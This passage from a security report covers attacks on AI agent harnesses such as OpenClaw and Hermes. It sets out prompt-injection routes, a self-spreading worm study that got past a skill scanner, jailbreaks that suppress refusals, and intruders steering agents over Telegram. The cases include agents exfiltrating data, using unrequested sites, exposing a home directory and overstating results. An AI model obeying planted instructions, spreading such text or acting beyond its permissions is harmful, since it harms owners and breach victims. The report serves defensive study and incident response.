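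That advice is sound, because a short instruction can fit in a shortened value and agents read many other records. Suwansathit and colleagues list OpenClaw flaws in which outside text reached the model through error-monitoring logs, link names and folder names. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU125275 Trust Boundary Violation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a related mistake from April, in which OpenClaw presented the output of some background commands to the model as trusted system events. Any text planted in that output therefore had more authority than it would have had in a log entry.

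### Messages from other sessions

OpenClaw agents can send messages to one another's sessions. Model providers require a conversation to alternate between a user and an assistant, so OpenClaw stored each incoming message under the role "user". Until February 2026, it did not record that another agent had sent the message. An attacker who took over an agent that reads web pages could have used it to send orders to a second agent with wider permissions, which would have received them as if the owner had typed them. GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026) rates the flaw as high severity.

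The fix, also in version 2026.2.13, labels each message as coming from an outside user, another session or OpenClaw's own internal system. Suwansathit and colleagues explain that the role is still "user" because a new role could break compatibility with the companies' services. When OpenClaw rebuilds a conversation for the model, it adds a short marker to any message that came from another session.

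OpenClaw's code also uses the label to keep these messages out of the memories it saves, which works regardless of what the model does. The marker in the prompt helps only if the model follows it. OpenClaw's documentation states that the receiving agent "should" treat such messages as data from a tool, but Ye and colleagues found that models often judge who is speaking by how the text sounds, even when a tag identifies the source.

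Claude Code relies less on the model. According to Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, a session cannot answer another session's permission prompt by sending it a message, and any action requested in the message must still pass the receiving session's permission rules. The ban on changing configuration at another session's request is weaker because it is only an instruction to the model. Users can hold or refuse messages from other sessions. OpenClaw lets agents on the same gateway message each other by default, but owners can limit which agents may contact each other.

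### ClawWorm

Agents with different owners can also meet in group chats, where an infection could spread between them. In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a worm (an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next) for OpenClaw agents. The first version of the paper reported 85% success in 180 trials. A revised version, which renames the attack AgentWorm, reports 63% in 2,250 trials on five models.

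An infected agent urges another agent in the chat to add some steps to its AGENTS.md, as if this were routine setup. One part of the added text makes the new victim carry out the attacker's task whenever a session starts, and the other makes it pass the instructions on when it replies in a shared channel.

For the larger test, Zhang and colleagues ran several copies of OpenClaw on one computer and connected them through a simulated chat channel. They infected the first agent themselves, then let the agents talk for up to three attempts of eight turns each. The instructions arrived through a web page, a skill or a direct message. The task was to collect details about the computer, waste its processing power or fetch orders from a website. They ran 50 trials of each of the nine combinations of route and task on each model.

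A trial counted as a success only if the victim saved the worm's instructions, carried out the task after a restart, and included the instructions in its reply to an ordinary request.

| Model | Saved the instructions | Carried out the task | Passed the instructions on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
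| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Most failed attacks failed at the first stage, often because the model refused to edit AGENTS.md. Kimi-K2.5 also blocked many of the commands after saving them. Attacks through skills had the highest success rate, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. Against DeepSeek-V3.2, attacks succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%.

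In all 90 further trials, the instructions were still in AGENTS.md after five restarts. Across 90 chains of infection, each followed for up to five steps, those that used skills averaged 4.8 steps. Those that used direct messages averaged 3.0, because each model reworded the instructions and gradually weakened them.

The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, but less well. Hermes scans skills before installing them, and its scanner blocked the original version every time, so Zhang and colleagues rewrote the worm to get past it. The new version succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with MiniMax-M2.5, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model. The rate was lower partly because Hermes loads a skill's full text only when a conversation calls for it.

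### What stopped the worm

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on four of the models. Written warnings in the agent's own files reduced the worm's success rate from 65% to 37% at best, even when they forbade the agent to edit those files on outside instructions. The warning and the worm's text were then in the same place, and the model often followed the worm's text because its steps were more specific.

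Restricting commands stopped the intruder's task in every trial, but agents still saved the instructions 75% of the time and passed them on 70% of the time. This happened because OpenClaw writes files with a separate tool that the command rules do not cover. An owner might see nothing wrong with such an agent while it infected others.

The sandbox stopped all three stages in every trial, because changes to AGENTS.md stayed in a temporary container and never reached the real file. Owners would lose this protection if they chose the OpenClaw option that gives sandboxed tools write access to the real workspace. Few owners seem to use a sandbox. It was off in all 50 backed-up or active configurations that Zhang and colleagues found on GitHub, though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

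The success rates probably overstate how easily the worm would spread in real chats. The simulated channel delivered messages through OpenClaw's command line, so the trials apparently did not test the sender checks, which by default make a Telegram agent ignore groups. People in a real group might also notice one agent telling another to edit its instructions. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

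The researchers also project that the worm would infect about 95% of a network of 40,000 agents even if all of them used Kimi-K2.5. This assumes that in each cycle every agent is in contact with five others and owners clean up only 5% of infections. Real agents may have far fewer contacts, so the projection is weak evidence about any actual network. The results for the defences are more useful, because they follow from how OpenClaw writes files.

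### Cleaning up

An owner who finds one altered file or unfamiliar channel should assume that there are others. The order of repairs matters too, since Zenity Labs' scheduled task would have undone a repair to SOUL.md within two minutes. These attacks suggest the following sequence:

1. Stop the gateway and disconnect the computer from the network, so that no more orders arrive and the agent cannot contact others.
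2. From a different computer, revoke every token and key the agent could read, including its messaging tokens.
3. Check both OpenClaw's scheduled jobs and the operating system's, and delete any that nobody can account for.
4. Remove unfamiliar channels, approved senders and paired devices.
5. Restore the instruction files, memories and skills from a copy made before the attack.
6. Issue new tokens and reconnect.

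Revoking a key means cancelling it at the service that issued it. Replacing it in OpenClaw is not enough, because the intruder's copy would still work. OpenClaw also leaves the old key in its secret store until the owner removes it.

OpenClaw's change history can help owners find a channel they did not add, because it records changes to the settings file, including edits made outside OpenClaw. It lists which settings changed but not their values, and it does not track edits to SOUL.md or the memory files. An intruder who can run commands could also alter the history, since it is stored on the same computer, so a clean history does not prove that the settings are untouched.

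The owner should not leave the clean-up to the agent, because it would be following the instructions the intruder changed. Any other agents that shared a chat with the hijacked one need checking, even if they seem to behave normally. If the intruder installed a program such as Sliver, repairing the agent will not remove it, so the safest course is to wipe the computer and reinstall the operating system.

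## Messaging apps as command-and-control links for intruders

Researchers at Zenity Labs used a Telegram bot to send orders to an agent they had hijacked. The bot was a command and control (C2) link, which an intruder uses to send orders to machines or agents and get results back. Intruders used chat services this way long before there were agents to hijack, and some now run their own harnesses over them.

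### Why chat services suit intruders

A firewall normally stops outsiders from connecting to a computer inside a home or office network, so malware on that computer has to open the connection itself. NVISO's *The Detection & Response Chronicles* explains how malware does this with Telegram. The intruder registers a bot and puts the bot's token in the malware. The malware polls Telegram for new messages, carries out any commands it finds, and uploads text or files to the chat. OpenClaw also polls for its owner's messages.

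Datadog's *From IRC to Instant Messaging* (2024) notes that hosting companies have become more vigilant about intruders renting servers, and that network monitoring has got better at detecting disguised C2 traffic. A chat service is reliable, encrypts the traffic and is free to use. Many organisations also allow connections to it because their staff use it, so blocking Telegram or Discord, unlike blocking a rented server, can cut off staff as well as the intruder.

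Early malware such as Agobot and SDBot received commands over IRC, an older group-chat system. Intruders later moved to Discord and Telegram. About 15.7% of 1,397 malicious Python packages in Datadog's collection used chat platforms for command and control or to deliver malware.

Governments use the method too. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned of one case on 20 March 2026 in *Government of Iran Cyber Actors Deploy Telegram C2 to Push Malware*. According to HSToday's *Iranian Cyber Actors Using Telegram for Malware Delivery, FBI FLASH Warns*, Iran's intelligence ministry had used malware controlled through Telegram since autumn 2023 against dissidents, opposition journalists and others. The malware, which needed no AI model, posed as a common Windows program, then connected the computer to Telegram bots through which the intruders could copy files and screen images.

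### Sending a goal instead of commands

An intruder who wants a company's customer list and is using conventional malware has to send a command to list the folders, read the result, send another command to open one of them, and so on. If the intruder is using an agent, they can ask for the customer list and the model will generate the commands.

The intruder also has less to build, because Hermes Agent already has a Telegram adapter, a command runner, a memory and a way to load skills. These features let an owner check disk space from a phone, and an intruder can use them the same way to attack a server.

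Intruders have also used messaging apps other than Telegram. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) describes an operation that the security company Acronis calls BOSSAI. One person used WeChat and LINE to assign tasks to agents running on more than ten models and to follow their progress. Several of the tools ran without approval prompts. The operation's targets included government systems in Taiwan and universities in Thailand.

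### DeepSeek, Hermes and 460 targets

In July 2026, Unit 42 published the most detailed account of an intruder controlling an agent by chat. The intruder, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, sent instructions over Telegram to Hermes Agent, which used a DeepSeek model. Across the campaign, the intruder tried to exploit more than 460 targets, using both automated and manual methods.

The intruder had equipped Hermes with three attack skills. One came with the framework and contained jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. The intruder had written the other two, one for attacking web terminals and one for searching FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected systems. An MCP connector let the agent search FOFA directly and prepare vulnerability scans.

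Unit 42 recovered the log of a 7 May session, which contained no further instructions after the initial task. The agent began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded public attack code, found 84 Langflow servers through FOFA and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed either automatic login or a public workflow, and the server had neither.

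The agent then judged Langflow a poor target and looked for a better one. It compared how widely people used ten families of software, searched GitHub for popular attack code, and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. FOFA listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 addresses, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The n8n attack required a form that accepted files without a login, but every form the agent found required a login. A scan of more than 50 other Chinese systems also found no suitable form.

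The intruder had more success working by hand:

| Software attacked | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | Failed |
| n8n | Agent | Failed |
| Citrix NetScaler | Manual | Data stolen from three organisations |
| Marimo notebooks | Manual | Commands run on 11 servers |
| Apache Tomcat | Manual | Attempts to open remote control of nine servers |
| Windows VPN software | Manual | Attempts to open remote control of three systems |
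| Palo Alto Networks' PAN-OS | Manual | Non-working attack code downloaded but never run |

Some reports overstate what the agent did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* opens by saying the intruder used language models to compromise systems in Asia. It later says the agent moved on to all the listed flaws, although its own list marks most of them as manual. The mistake is understandable, because Unit 42's summary also says the agent's research led it to all seven entries in the table.

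The evidence doesn't support crediting the Hermes agent with the thefts, but AI may still have helped with the manual attacks, for example by writing some of the code. The intruder had given Codex full access to folders of attack code, but Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations and could not confirm that the intruder used it.

Unit 42 estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That seems high, since the agent probed a few dozen addresses in the session and people have long used scripts for such scans. Its ability to change plans after a failure was more important, because an ordinary scanning script doesn't do that.

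The agent also exposed the operation to investigators. While carrying out an order sent over Telegram, it started a file server that made the intruder's entire home directory available on the internet. Investigators could read the API keys, target lists, attack scripts and session logs. The intruder had taken other precautions, such as emptying folders of attack code after use, but the agent had access to the whole directory and no instruction to stay in a separate folder.

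### Hermes and Thailand's finance ministry

The same month, the security company Hunt.io and the researcher Bob Diachenko reported on another operation that used Hermes. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) is based on 585 files that the intruders left in open folders on a server in Hong Kong. Hermes ran on that server in unattended mode.

Five of the files are logs that show the agent looking for ways to gain administrator rights on a ministry computer, listing the computer's services and files, and searching a folder of documents and personnel records belonging to the Permanent Secretary's office. Other files show that the intruders had planted a web shell on a ministry server. A web shell is a small program that runs commands sent through a website.

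The logs don't show how the intruders first got in, and Hunt.io found no evidence that they copied the documents out. Some of the other files are weaker evidence than they might seem. For example, saved cookies from a ministry control panel show that the intruders reached its web page, but not that they logged in.

Five logs are weak evidence for Hunt.io's description of the attack as largely driven by Hermes, because the folders also held many scripts written for particular ministry systems, which a person could have run. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* says that the agent explored the network independently. The agent did run without approval prompts, but judging by the logs, a person told it to search the document folder.

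It is not established whether these intruders used Telegram. Hunt.io found a web control panel for Hermes and a direct SSH connection to the server, but does not mention a messaging app. The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026) describes the case next to Unit 42's, so readers could easily assume that both intruders sent commands the same way. The intruders' own malware, which they called Hades, used ordinary web connections for command and control.

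Hunt.io also searched for other Hermes servers and found 575 publicly readable result files. It says these were on intruders' servers, but the search matched only a folder name that Hermes uses for all its users, so some of the files may belong to ordinary users who exposed them by accident.

### The attacks that worked in November

Unit 42 argued in July that the agent had narrowly failed and would have succeeded against less well configured targets. Cases from the autumn support this.

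ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company SOCRadar. A French-speaking intruder with little technical skill, whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost, gave a Hermes agent 1,801 plain-language orders over nine days in November. The agent stole an insurer's customer database by exploiting a flaw, unpatched since 2023, in the insurer's copy of Metabase, a program for viewing business data. It also took about 8.6 gigabytes of files from town halls through a storage system with a weak administrator password. The stolen archives went to a Telegram bot.

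The agent attacked more than 50 targets. Of the 14 that SOCRadar analysed in depth, the agent fully breached two, partially breached three, failed to breach four, and only gathered information about the other five. One-time login codes stopped all 11 of its password-guessing scripts. The agent found 49 addresses belonging to banks but could not reach any of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved locations.

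That account covers a single server, but on 27 November, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reported evidence from a second server that the agent had taken over 1,093 Metabase servers in four weeks. One old flaw in a widely used program is enough for a campaign of that size, since an agent can repeat the same attack on one server after another.

Another intruder gave few orders. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecommunications company and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. Malbear Labs, which found the agent's session transcripts, reports that the intruder chose the target network, put three computers off limits and otherwise sent messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". When security software blocked a tool for tunnelling through the network, the agent wrote a replacement. The agent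 wrote that it had reached millions of patient records, but Malbear Labs doesn't report whether any victim confirmed this, and agents can overstate their results.

Investigators learned of all these operations because somebody had left a folder open to the internet. So the known cases may overrepresent careless intruders, and investigators can't tell from them how many others run agents without making this mistake.

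### Harnesses on other people's machines

An intruder can also install the harness on the victim's computer. The best-known early example involved Cline, a coding agent distributed through npm, a public library of software packages. On 17 February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw.

*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of the cause. Cline's agent for sorting bug reports on GitHub read text from any GitHub user and could run shell commands. An attacker could put an instruction in a report's title and run code on the machine that processed it. That machine could not publish software, but it shared a cache with the one that could. The attacker could plant altered files there to gain access to the tokens used to publish Cline.

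The researcher Adnan Khan reported the problem on 1 January, but Cline acted only after he made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes but deleted the wrong npm token. A management page then showed no active tokens, so the staff believed they had finished. Eight days later an unknown party used the token that should have been deleted.

The altered version was available for about eight hours. According to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*, the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan says the installation posed no security risk. The added script installed OpenClaw without connecting it to an intruder's messaging account, so the package gave nobody control, but whoever published it could just as easily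 have added that connection. Cline now publishes without long-lived tokens and has removed the agent that read bug reports.

ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet of the same name, a group of hijacked computers under common control. Carbonato spreads through Docker services that accept internet connections without a login. It takes over the host through a container with full privileges, then installs Hermes unchanged and replaces its SOUL.md file with a 39-line prompt.

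The prompt makes the agent act as a hacker called GH0ST that takes orders over Telegram, maintains its access to the computer and collects credentials, especially API keys for AI services. Antivirus software looks for malicious programs, but this harness is the same one that legitimate users install. Most of the malicious content in this part of the attack is a page of written instructions, as in many malicious skills.

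Хакер's *Ботнет Carbonato использует ИИ для захвата незащищенных Docker-хостов* (2026) stresses that ThreatDown found an interactive loop rather than a fully automatic attack. The intruder sets a task, and the agent chooses and runs the commands. Ordinary scripts handle the spreading automatically by scanning nearby networks every five minutes.

The Hermes agent can have been part of the botnet for about six months at most, because Nous Research released it only in February 2026 and ThreatDown's material ends in August 2026. The dates therefore don't support the expert quoted in CNews' *ИИ-ботнет с функциями червя захватывает Docker-хосты* (2026), who takes the campaign's nearly two years undetected as a sign that attacks with AI work. ThreatDown's material goes back to October 2024 and includes a separate fraud with fake cryptocurrency wallets.

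### When the intruder is an employee

An employee, or someone holding an employee's unlocked phone, may not need to break in. In tests described in *Hermes AI Agent Detection and the End of Claude’s Dominance*, researchers at the security company DTEX installed Hermes on Windows and Mac computers and controlled it entirely from Telegram on a phone.

In one test they asked for files about confidential projects. Hermes searched the computer, downloaded a compression program, packed the files into a password-protected archive and split it to fit Telegram's size limit. It then sent the pieces to the phone with the password and instructions for joining them. In one run the Telegram transfer failed, so Hermes uploaded the data to a file-sharing site nobody had told it to use and sent a link.

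In the other test, Hermes was told to set up Caldera, a program that imitates an intruder so that companies can test their defences. The agent built the parts it needed and ran 12 attack techniques, including tampering with the computer's event logs, then undid its changes. It didn't object, except to remind the user to have permission. The tests took between 10 and 35 minutes.

DTEX attributes this cooperation to Hermes having looser guardrails than Claude. But Hermes is a harness that can run many models, and refusals come mostly from the model, so Hermes and Claude aren't directly comparable. The tests show what an employee could do on a computer without controls on unapproved agents, but they didn't measure how often employees do it. DTEX also sells software for catching employees who do.

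### Detecting an agent under orders

Network monitoring can show that a computer contacted Telegram, but the content is encrypted, so it is more useful to know which program made the connection. NVISO recommends searching for connections to Telegram's bot service from programs other than web browsers, particularly command-line tools that malware often uses. Any such connection from a database server is suspicious, but one from a programmer's laptop may come from an OpenClaw agent that the employer has approved.

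A defender therefore needs to know which agents should be present. DTEX lists signs that Hermes is present, though they don't show whose orders it is following. They include a gateway that keeps running in the background, a setting that starts it automatically and folders of skills. In DTEX's tests, the most reliable single sign was a shell snapshot that appeared with every tool call.

Salivio (2026), in *DTEX warns Telegram & WhatsApp AI agents risk exfiltration*, reports that when a chat app sent a message to a local OpenClaw agent, the message text could appear among the details the operating system keeps about each running program. Security software on the computer could read an intruder's orders there, even though nobody could read them on the network. DTEX also found that agents in containers were sometimes easier to spot than agents running directly on the computer, because the programs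 that manage containers leave more traces.

Хакер lists an altered SOUL.md, unexpected Telegram traffic and outgoing SSH tunnels as signs of Carbonato infection. Comparing SOUL.md with a known good copy takes little effort and would also catch the changes Zenity Labs made.

### Why blocking Telegram is only a partial answer

NVISO advises organisations to block Telegram's bot service wherever they have no business need for it, and Datadog recommends blocking chat services on sensitive production systems. This is good advice for servers, which seldom have a reason to send chat messages. How much it achieves depends on where the agent runs:

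| Case | Where the harness ran | Effect of blocking Telegram on the victim's network |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Hermes campaign | The intruder's own server | None, because the orders never crossed the victim's network |
| Thai finance ministry | The intruders' server in Hong Kong | None known |
| Carbonato | The victim's Docker host | Stops orders to the agent but leaves the SSH tunnel open |
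| DTEX tests | The employee's computer | Stops that route, though Hermes found another when Telegram failed |

According to DTEX, more than 20 other messaging services could replace Telegram, including Slack and Teams, which many companies can't block. DTEX also suggests restricting web addresses that begin with "api", where this suits the organisation. That would cover Telegram's bot service but also break a lot of ordinary software.

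Malware can also use a trusted site just to look up the address of its real C2 server. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes malware that read a poem on GitHub and converted four of its words into the numbers of a server's address. The intruder moved the botnet to a new server 11 times by changing the words. Blocking every chat service would not have stopped the malware from reading the poem unless GitHub was blocked too.

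For a server, a short list of permitted destinations is better than a list of forbidden ones. The permitted list would block Telegram, the file-sharing site and the tunnel unless somebody had added them. Such a list is impractical for laptops, because people need to visit too many sites.

When the agent runs on the intruder's own machine, the victim has to rely on ordinary defences, such as the login codes and connection limits that held against BabidiGhost's agent.

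### What refusals and account bans achieved

The company that runs the model can also act, because it receives every request. In the DeepSeek case, OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its models had refused requests that broke its rules. After repeated attempts, and before Unit 42 had shared its findings, OpenAI's safety systems disabled an account that OpenAI believes belonged to the intruder. The intruder used Claude Code only to test connections. Unit 42 thinks, plausibly, that such controls probably pushed the intruder towards DeepSeek. If so, the controls kept two companies' models out of most of the campaign but didn't stop it.

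Refusals hindered intruders even less in November. BabidiGhost's agent sent 5,779 requests to its model, which refused 41 of them (0.7%), according to ThreatRoundup. The intruder had replaced the agent's SOUL.md with one that discouraged refusals and added a program that intervened when the model refused. Malbear Labs found no refusals in the transcripts from the telecommunications attack, where a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters included an instruction to treat any refusal as a malfunction.

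Simple lies can also work. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*, reports that an intruder got help from Google's coding agent by claiming to be an authorised security tester. A model can't easily check this claim, and refusing everyone who makes it would make the model useless to the many people who are authorised testers.

Cutting off access to the model works better than refusing individual requests. BabidiGhost's activity on the first server stopped on 14 November, when the API key that the agent used was revoked. The malware already on victims' computers kept contacting its server until the next day because it didn't need a model to do that. Revoking a key doesn't work against intruders who run a model on their own hardware, since they don't need one.

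Intruders can also use other people's keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon tracked from 3 October to 5 November. Agents built on Artex, an open-source tool for security testing, searched exposed AI applications for API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a shared pool. They used the pool to pay for the model requests behind further searches. Revoking one of those keys would have interrupted the victim's service, while the agents carried on with the others.

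## What flaw counts, audits and comparisons show

In roughly its first six months, OpenClaw published more than 500 security advisories, each describing one flaw. Critics see that number as evidence of weak design, while the maintainers say it shows that many people are checking the code. Both have a point, but the number also depends on which reports the maintainers accept as flaws.

### 470 advisories, part by part

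Suwansathit and colleagues took 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and sorted them by the part of OpenClaw where the faulty operation happened. They also classified the attackers' techniques, and for selected flaws they compared the code before and after the repair.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories in the February set | Advisories by 15 April | Share of the April total |
|---|---|---|---|
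| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command policy (allowlists and approvals) | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch (code that carries out tool calls, such as file and browser actions) | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Containers | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plug-ins | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Other parts | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

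Parts of the paper still discuss the earlier set of 190. For example, its count of thirteen advisories about changeable names comes from the first 35 channel advisories, so the full 119 may include more.

The gateway has the most flaws rated critical or high, with 7 critical and 47 high. It has three times as many flaws as containers do, but a typical one isn't much worse. About 45% of gateway advisories are rated critical or high, compared with 41% for containers.

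The command policy fell from first place in February to third in April, although its total grew by 31. The ranking partly reflects where people looked for flaws, so the drop doesn't show that the policy became safer relative to the gateway. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that one company's AI system found 15 flaws in a couple of weeks in February, while Suwansathit and colleagues count only 73 advisories from all sources up to 16 February.

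By Suwansathit and colleagues' dates, the rate of advisories rose from about four a day until mid-February to more than twelve a day for the rest of that month, then fell to about five a day from March to mid-April. 360 Vulnerability Research Institute's *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Risk Analysis* (2026), by contrast, describes a clear acceleration, to more than four a day.

OpenClaw's code was also changing very fast. GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) reports more than 80,000 commits (saved changes to the code) by 26 August, an average of well over 250 a day. Few projects that get as much attention change that quickly, and each change can introduce a mistake.

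Totals from vulnerability databases need even more care. The security company Corgea lists several OpenClaw flaws twice, with the second entry labelled a duplicate, so counting the rows gives too high a total. Severity scores are also unreliable. The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) gives 6.3 as a second score for the Claw Chain writing flaw that Cyera rated 9.6.

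### Why prompt injection barely shows up

Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the context window, but this count is a poor measure of how serious prompt injection is. Advisories normally cover faults in code, and a planted instruction can work without such a fault.

The maintainers also close reports that show only that the model was manipulated, so most successful injections never become advisories. The backdoor that Zenity Labs built in February needed no software flaw and would not have added to the total. The name-matching mistake accounts for thirteen advisories because developers made it separately in one adapter after another. The table therefore reflects how many repairs were made more than how dangerous each kind of problem is.

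Injection can also be the first step in attacks that the table lists under other parts. In the gateway attack that Suwansathit and colleagues reconstructed, planted text first had to get the model to make a tool call, but the advisories concern the gateway code that handled the call. Only one advisory concerns messages between agents, but Zhang and colleagues' worm spread through such messages.

### The dispute over invalid reports

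Peter Steinberger published the maintainers' own figures on OpenClaw's blog, covering reports received between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The figures below for less severe reports are the totals minus the critical reports.

| Severity on GitHub | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 (87%) | 0 |
| Everything else | 1,200 | 521 | 651 (54%) | 28 |
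| All reports | 1,309 | 535 | 746 (57%) | 28 |

Steinberger writes that the closer a report is to critical, the more likely it is to be nonsense. The figures fit that claim but may exaggerate the pattern. A real flaw reported as critical no longer counts as critical if the maintainers publish it as high, while a rejected report may keep the label its author chose.

The maintainers judge whether each report is valid against OpenClaw's declared trust model, a document that sets out whom the software trusts and what it is supposed to allow. A valid report has to show that someone crossed a boundary set by that model. Steinberger's examples of invalid reports include "the agent runs commands, therefore RCE" (remote code execution) and complaints that a person who already has the token can do harm.

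This rule is reasonable. People install OpenClaw so that it will run commands, and a report that starts with a stolen token doesn't explain how an attacker would get one. The maintainers also needed a way to sort the reports. Steinberger recalls that five a year used to be annoying and says that fifteen a day breaks the process. The developers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, had the same problem and ended their bug bounty in January after a flood of technical-sounding reports that contained nothing exploitable.

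The rule can fail because the trust model may be wrong. The gateway trusted local connections until Oasis Security showed that any website could open one. Endor Labs, a security company that reported seven flaws in February, argues that settings, model output and the details in tool calls all need checking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*. Several of the flaws it reported existed because no layer of the software checked the input. A maintainer who assumes that settings always come from the owner could easily dismiss such a report.

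The maintainers don't apply the rule as strictly as Steinberger's examples suggest. GitLab's advisory database lists a published flaw that let an attacker reach files outside the folder for agent sessions. The attacker first had to log in to the gateway, so the maintainers could have argued that anyone with a login is trusted. Publishing the flaw was the right decision, but it shows that deciding which flaws are valid is partly a matter of judgement.

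The product has also changed since Steinberger described it as built for one trusted person per agent. OpenClaw now promotes a feature called Multiplayer. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an article in The Register, reports that version 2.0 lets several people share one agent in a cloud session, while a new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. The trust model still works for colleagues who would trust each other with everything the agent can reach, but many wouldn't. The maintainers will find it harder to dismiss problems between users as misuse if they promote sharing. However, Steinberger says that most of the early hardening already dealt with threats between users, even where ordinary owners lost some features as a result.

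The 57% figure comes from the maintainers, who were judging reports about their own software. Steinberger gives four one-line examples and mentions no outside check. An independent review of a random sample of the 746 would be much better evidence than either side has given.

### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit avoids some of these problems, because a known team searches the code and confirms what it finds. The security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme in which engineers use AI models to search open-source software for flaws. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the engineers review findings before the maintainers see them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the engineers filed 51 issues and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week.

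OpenClaw published its account of the audit in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that account, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The flaws appeared in 27 private advisories, so the two counts differ here too.

ClawBeat lists several recurring causes:

- **Permissions that got lost between steps.** Suppose an owner bars an agent from sending email, and the agent hands part of a job to a helper agent. The helper has to inherit the ban, or the agent can get round it by delegating.
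- **Several internal names for one thing.** A rule that blocks an account under one name does nothing if another part of the software refers to the account by a different name.
- **A check on one thing and an action on another.** The OpenShell races were an example of this.
- **Permissions checked only at the start of a long job.** If an owner removes a colleague's access at noon, a task the colleague started at eleven should lose it too.

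OpenClaw's release notes list changes that fit these causes, though they may not all come from the audit. One stops helper agents from overriding a ban on a tool, and another makes actions in the control panel follow the user's permissions.

The auditors found no critical flaws, which is encouraging after the 14 that the maintainers had published by April. But they still found 24 flaws after more than a thousand reports from the public, so those reports had missed a good deal. Comparing 24 with 470 would be a mistake, because one team with limited time can be expected to find fewer flaws than everybody together over several months.

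Trail of Bits is independent of OpenClaw, but the programme that arranged the audit is less independent because OpenAI provides OpenClaw with computing resources and employs Steinberger. ClawBeat says OpenClaw fixed all "actionable" issues in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, but it is unclear whether that means all 24.

The same kinds of mistake continue to appear in related products. On 26 September, stack.watch listed a flaw in ClawHub's preview of profile pictures. ClawHub checked whether the text of an image's web address looked private, but not which server the address led to. An attacker could therefore supply a harmless-looking name that pointed to an internal server. ClawHub is a separate product from the harness, so the audit may not have covered it.

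### Whether OpenClaw is typical

Most public research concerns open-source harnesses because anybody can read their code. Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agents in 2025 and found much the same weaknesses, although companies could reasonably hope that their stricter reviews make such products safer.

IBM's test of the bug-fixing assistant found problems beyond the allowlist. Once the researchers controlled the assistant's container, they could connect from it to their own server and reach cloud storage that held copies of other customers' repositories. The developers had assumed that infrastructure already used for ordinary applications would be safe enough for an agent.

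The other product let customers build chatbots with tools, including one that ran Python code. The researchers asked a chatbot to write and run a program that would give them remote control of its container. The model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. Customers could also write their own tools and run them from a debugging page without involving the model, so its refusals would have made no difference there. The container had no limits on outgoing connections, and files from one customer's session could remain for the next.

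These two products show that stricter development is not enough to prevent the mistakes found in OpenClaw. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and IBM's researchers had access to the code of the first.

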